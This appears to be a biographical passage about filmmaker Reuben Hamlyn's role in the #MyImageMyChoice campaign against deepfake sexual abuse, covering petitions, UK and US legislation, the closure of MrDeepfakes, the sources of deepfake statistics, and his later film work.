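While making "Another Body", Compton and Hamlyn helped to build #MyImageMyChoice, a coalition of survivors and advocates that works against image-based sexual abuse of every kind, including deepfake abuse. The campaign first sought to change the law in England and Wales. In My Image My Choice's petition *#MyImageMyChoice! Change laws on sharing private images without consent*, which 45,683 people signed, two survivors explain why the law should change. Ellesha reported a former partner for uploading intimate videos of her to Pornhub. Police dropped the case and told her she could not prove that he had intended to cause distress. Ruby and 30 other women from her home town discovered their private pictures on a forum on the same day, and she says the police blamed them for it.

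The petition asked Parliament to treat image-based sexual abuse as a sexual offence, give every complainant anonymity, cover threats and fake images, stop requiring proof of motive, and extend legal aid. The list came from a report by Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, and her colleagues.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, was already reviewing the subject. According to Willa's *#MYIMAGEMYCHOICE Campaign*, testimony from the coalition's survivors contributed to the review. The Law Commission's *Appendix 1* confirms that My Image My Choice was one of 354 respondents to the consultation, as was McGlynn. In July 2022 the Law Commission recommended making it a crime to share pornographic deepfakes without consent, but these documents don't show whether the campaign's evidence changed the result. Walker (2022) reported in *'It was horrendous'*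 that Compton called the proposals "just the first step" and wanted money for survivor services and for getting images taken down.

### MrDeepfakes, Washington and the summit

My Image My Choice's second large petition, *#BlockMrDeepfakes and the 9500+ websites dedicated to image-based sexual abuse*, was aimed at companies and collected 58,023 signatures. The campaign called MrDeepfakes the world's biggest deepfake pornography site, with over 14 million hits a month, and complained that it was the first result on Google for "deepfake porn". It asked search engines such as Google, internet providers such as Verizon and card companies such as Visa to block these sites. Blocking a whole site would cover every woman on it, whereas a survivor who gets one video removed has to start again when somebody uploads another.

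In the United States, President Biden set up a task force on online harassment in June 2022, which the White House (2024) says led to action across 12 federal departments and agencies. Compton told Mullen that the campaign had been involved in the White House's report on the subject, and that officials had invited some of its survivors to Washington. She told GirlTalkHQ that testimony from Taylor and Gibi had been "pivotal" in getting deepfake pornography into Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, though this is her assessment of her own campaign. She also told Mullen that the order did not seem to have changed survivors' material conditions much.

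In May 2024 the White House's *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* also asked payment processors, app stores and others to act. These requests resemble the petition's demands, but officials could have got the idea without the petition, because NBC News had reported more than a year earlier on the part played by Google, Visa and Mastercard.

The campaign held a two-day online summit on deepfake abuse in March 2024 with the Reclaim Coalition, the dating company Bumble and other partners. According to *AI Experts, Officials, and Survivors Talk Policy Solutions* (Williams, 2024), Compton opened the summit and a White House adviser spoke. A study the campaign had commissioned counted more than 270,000 sexual deepfakes on the open internet, up from just over 14,000 in 2019. The deepfakes it counted had over 4 billion views in total.

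Ding and Suresh (2025) used the campaign's data in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* to describe the websites, "nudifying" programs and paid services that make up the trade. Compton gave much of the credit for Congress's change in attitude to Taylor Swift fans, who protested when sexual deepfakes of the singer spread on X in January 2024. She told Kent that every senator started taking the campaign's calls after that.

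### Hamlyn's part in it

Accounts of who founded the campaign vary. Ellesha and Ruby write in the first petition that they set it up. Walker called Compton a co-founder, and Kent named only Compton as its creator. Compton told GirlTalkHQ that "the producers of 'Another Body'" had set it up. That could include Hamlyn, because Screen Daily's *Eye-opening doc about the growing threat of online deepfake pornography* lists him as a producer alongside Compton and Woodward. The review also says both directors run the campaign.

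SIMA Studios' *Impact Campaign* records a Catalyst Award for the film's campaign in 2025 and credits Woodward, Compton and Hamlyn as impact campaign producers. This is the clearest evidence of a formal role. Woodward published the coalition's description of itself on her company's website and her own, which suggests she helped organise and promote it from early on.

Compton did most of the campaign's recorded public work. Besides opening the summit, she represented My Image My Choice at a congressional roundtable in September 2024, where the Sexual Violence Prevention Association (SVPA, 2024) pictured her with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Impact Partners mentions activism in her biography but not in Hamlyn's. Hamlyn is on record arguing the case in public. He gave interviews about the film, discussed deepfakes on a podcast from Capital G Media (2024), and appeared with Compton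 on another podcast episode, Meredith for Real's *Ep. 279 Blurred Boundaries*, whose notes link to the MrDeepfakes petition. He may have done much more behind the scenes, as campaign producers usually do.

### What he argued

Hamlyn's main complaint was that people worried about the wrong deepfakes. He told Kermode in 2023 that fear of a fake Vladimir Putin starting a nuclear war was "very overblown", and that such fears were "completely eclipsing" the harm already being done to women. He thought making a sexual deepfake of a woman was worse than writing her phone number on a lavatory wall, because she sees herself in a sex scene she never agreed to. He considered such deepfakes a kind of reproduction of sexual violence.

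Hamlyn blamed not only the people who misused the technology but also the companies that helped them: Google for directing people to the sites, YouTube for carrying tutorials, and internet providers for leaving the sites accessible. He did not blame the technology itself. He told Smith that Verizon had blocked MrDeepfakes for a while and then unblocked it, which he took as proof that providers could act if they wanted to.

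He also thought 4chan drew people in gradually. Some of its threads, such as those for manga fans, were "quite sweet", but a young user there might follow a link to the board for sexual requests or extreme politics and start copying what they saw there. Compton had major reservations about closing such forums altogether, since others would replace them.

Hamlyn wanted governments to make deepfake pornography a crime, and he set out his reasons to Mullen. Makers and viewers tell themselves that it is legal and therefore acceptable, and a law would take away that excuse. It would also make it harder for a site like MrDeepfakes to run as a business. Campaigners could then press Google to stop sending people there, and ask internet providers why they were hosting illegal material. (Internet providers mostly carry websites rather than host them, but he could put the same question to a hosting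 company.)

But he opposed imprisonment. He expected hardly anyone would go to prison anyway, because local police were so bad, and Taylor's experience had given him reason to think so. Compton shared his doubts about punishing individuals.

The position is unusual, and part of it is weak. A ban may not do much to change makers' ethics if they learn that the police never enforce it. Compton told Rodgers that deepfake makers had realised during the pandemic that there were no consequences, and that the practice then grew into a business. Fines, bans or orders to delete material might provide some consequences short of prison, but somebody would still have to enforce them. The argument about companies is stronger, because a regulator can act against a website without finding or convicting the man who uploaded the video. McGlynn, also speaking to Rodgers, made a similar case for a clearer law,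 though she expected it to push these sites down Google's results, not to remove them altogether.

Hamlyn never presented a criminal law as sufficient. He told Kermode that it would probably not stop the abuse and would have to come with police training, help for victims and rules for platforms.

### Where 90 and 96 per cent come from

To support his complaint about political deepfakes, he told Kermode in March 2023 that 90 per cent of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography of women, and told Smith that November that 96 per cent were non-consensual pornography.

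"The State of Deepfakes", a 2019 report by Henry Ajder and colleagues at the deepfake detection company Deeptrace, is the source of the higher figure. The figure was four years old when Hamlyn used it, and it described the roughly 14,000 videos Deeptrace had found. Others have also lost track of its age. SVPA credits it to a 2023 report, although an event notice in Brooklyn Paper correctly dates it to 2019.

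The lower figure appears on screen in "Another Body". It most likely comes from Sensity, the new name for Deeptrace, which was one of the campaign's partners. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Sensity had consistently found 90 to 95 per cent of deepfake videos to be non-consensual pornography, and that about 90 per cent of this pornography showed women. Kent repeats both numbers, but Hamlyn conflates them. Multiplying them gives roughly 81 to 86 per cent for non-consensual pornography of women, still a large majority.

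Later research hardly weakens his point about that period. Rodgers cites a 2023 study by the company Security Hero, which found that 98 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and 99 per cent of those depicted women. But such counts depend on where researchers look, and videos on a dedicated pornography site are much easier to count than scam phone calls. The British government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* puts the number of deepfakes shared in 2025 at about eight million, up from half a million two years earlier, and includes fake audio and fraud. The figures of 90 and 96 per cent are therefore not a reliable description of deepfakes in 2026.

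### Objections

Hamlyn was right about what early news coverage emphasized, but he separated the political harm too sharply from the harm to women. Ding and Suresh cite research that found 35,545 sexual deepfake images of 26 members of Congress. At the campaign's summit, the White House adviser Cailin Crockett argued that this kind of abuse undermines democracy by keeping women out of public life. If she's right, legislators who worry about elections have a reason to worry about deepfake pornography too.

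Free speech is a harder problem. Hamlyn did not discuss it with Kermode, Smith or Mullen, but some of the summit's speakers addressed it. The lawyer Ann Olivarius wanted some restrictions on the First Amendment, which protects speech in the United States. Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, wanted to reform Section 230, the law that shields American websites from most liability for what their users post. The danger is that a company facing lawsuits will delete anything doubtful, including consensual pornography, sex education and satire, because it loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful picture.

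This objection is weaker against closing a site that exists to host non-consensual material, as Hamlyn asked, than against rules that make every platform remove pictures on request. The Take It Down Act, an American law passed in 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the Act has too few safeguards against false complaints and that small platforms would not have time to check complaints. Both are fair criticisms of the drafting. A penalty for knowingly false complaints and a way to appeal would address much of the first without making survivors wait.

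Ding and Suresh, by contrast, object to removal laws because survivors have to find the images and report them, often repeatedly, and many lack the time, money or emotional strength. The laws also don't stop the programs that make the images. Labels and watermarks don't help much either, since viewers often already know the video is fake. Hamlyn's plan to go after whole sites would spare survivors some of this work, but it suited a time when deepfake abuse depended heavily on a few well-known websites. It would do little about an app used in private to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph.

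### What has changed since

MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) cites research that counted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people on the site in November 2023. A notice on the site blamed data loss and a "critical service provider" that had permanently ended its service, and said the site would not return. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* could not establish which provider it was or why it had withdrawn. The campaign had spent years urging companies to cut the site off, which is apparently how it closed, but no evidence connects the campaign to the closure.

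The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, but President Trump didn't sign it until later that month, so the site was not yet subject to it. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish real or fabricated intimate images of a person without consent, with up to two years in prison when the person is an adult. Platforms had a year to set up removal systems, and Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission had begun enforcement by late May 2026.

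The Act gave Hamlyn the criminal law he wanted, but it included prison sentences, which he had not wanted, and provided less of the leverage he had sought. It covers websites that host such images but exempts broadband providers, and it punishes publishing a deepfake rather than making one. It also gives survivors no new right to sue. The Joyful Heart Foundation's *Image-based Abuse Initiative* notes that the existing federal right to sue over intimate images does not cover deepfakes. The DEFIANCE Act would fill that gap. The Senate has passed it twice, first in July 2024, but after the second vote it still needed to pass the House.

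Britain went further with the Online Safety Act of 2023, which made it an offence in England and Wales to share intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and removed the need to prove a motive. This met most of the changes to criminal law that Ellesha and Ruby had asked for, though the Act did not address legal aid. It also required platforms to deal with illegal content, which is close to the mechanism Hamlyn described. Fortune reported in January 2026 that a British investigation of X over allegedly illegal deepfakes risked a free-speech dispute with the United States.

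Making a deepfake without sharing it remained legal for longer. The Conservative government's bill on the subject lapsed when the government called the 2024 election, and Baroness Charlotte Owen then introduced her own. Parliament created the offence in 2025, and it took effect in February 2026. McGlynn, who had helped Owen draft her bill, credits the new offence to years of advocacy and cross-party support led by Owen. Her list of campaigns that joined her in petitioning for further action does not include #MyImageMyChoice.

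### New York University and the later films

Hamlyn had meanwhile gone back to fiction. He studied in New York University's graduate film programme with a scholarship from its Tisch School of the Arts and a W.T.C. Johnson Fellowship. In 2024 he told King's College London that he was finishing his master's degree and working on a fiction film, and that he planned to make another issue-based documentary afterwards.

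His short drama "Bitter Weeds" (2024) reached the shortlist for the Student Academy Awards. He followed it with "Sunday's Children" (2026), a 19-minute film about a man who badly wants to be a father and, over a weekend, falls in love with a woman who is convinced that God has told her not to have children. The Tirana Film Festival credits him as writer, director, editor and one of three producers, and he is also in the cast. The film premiered at Cannes in May 2026 in La Cinef, the festival's selection of films from film schools. Like "Roger", it sets two people with incompatible wishes against each other.

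He has also edited for other directors. TorinoFilmLab lists "Three Keenings", which premiered at Venice in 2024, and "Where Time Stood Still", which premiered at San Sebastián the same year. In 2026 he was editing and producing a short documentary, "In the Silence After", which Cannes chose for a showcase of unfinished work. It may partly realise the documentary he told King's he wanted to make, but his biography does not describe him as its director.

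No readily available record shows Hamlyn campaigning in 2025 or 2026. The SIMA award dates from 2025, but it recognised a campaign that had been running for years. His Tirana and TorinoFilmLab biographies both feature "Another Body" prominently and don't mention #MyImageMyChoice, though a fiction director has little reason to list a campaign in a festival programme. He may have continued to help privately. His current projects include his first fiction feature, which he took to TorinoFilmLab's ScriptLab in 2026 and which is in development.
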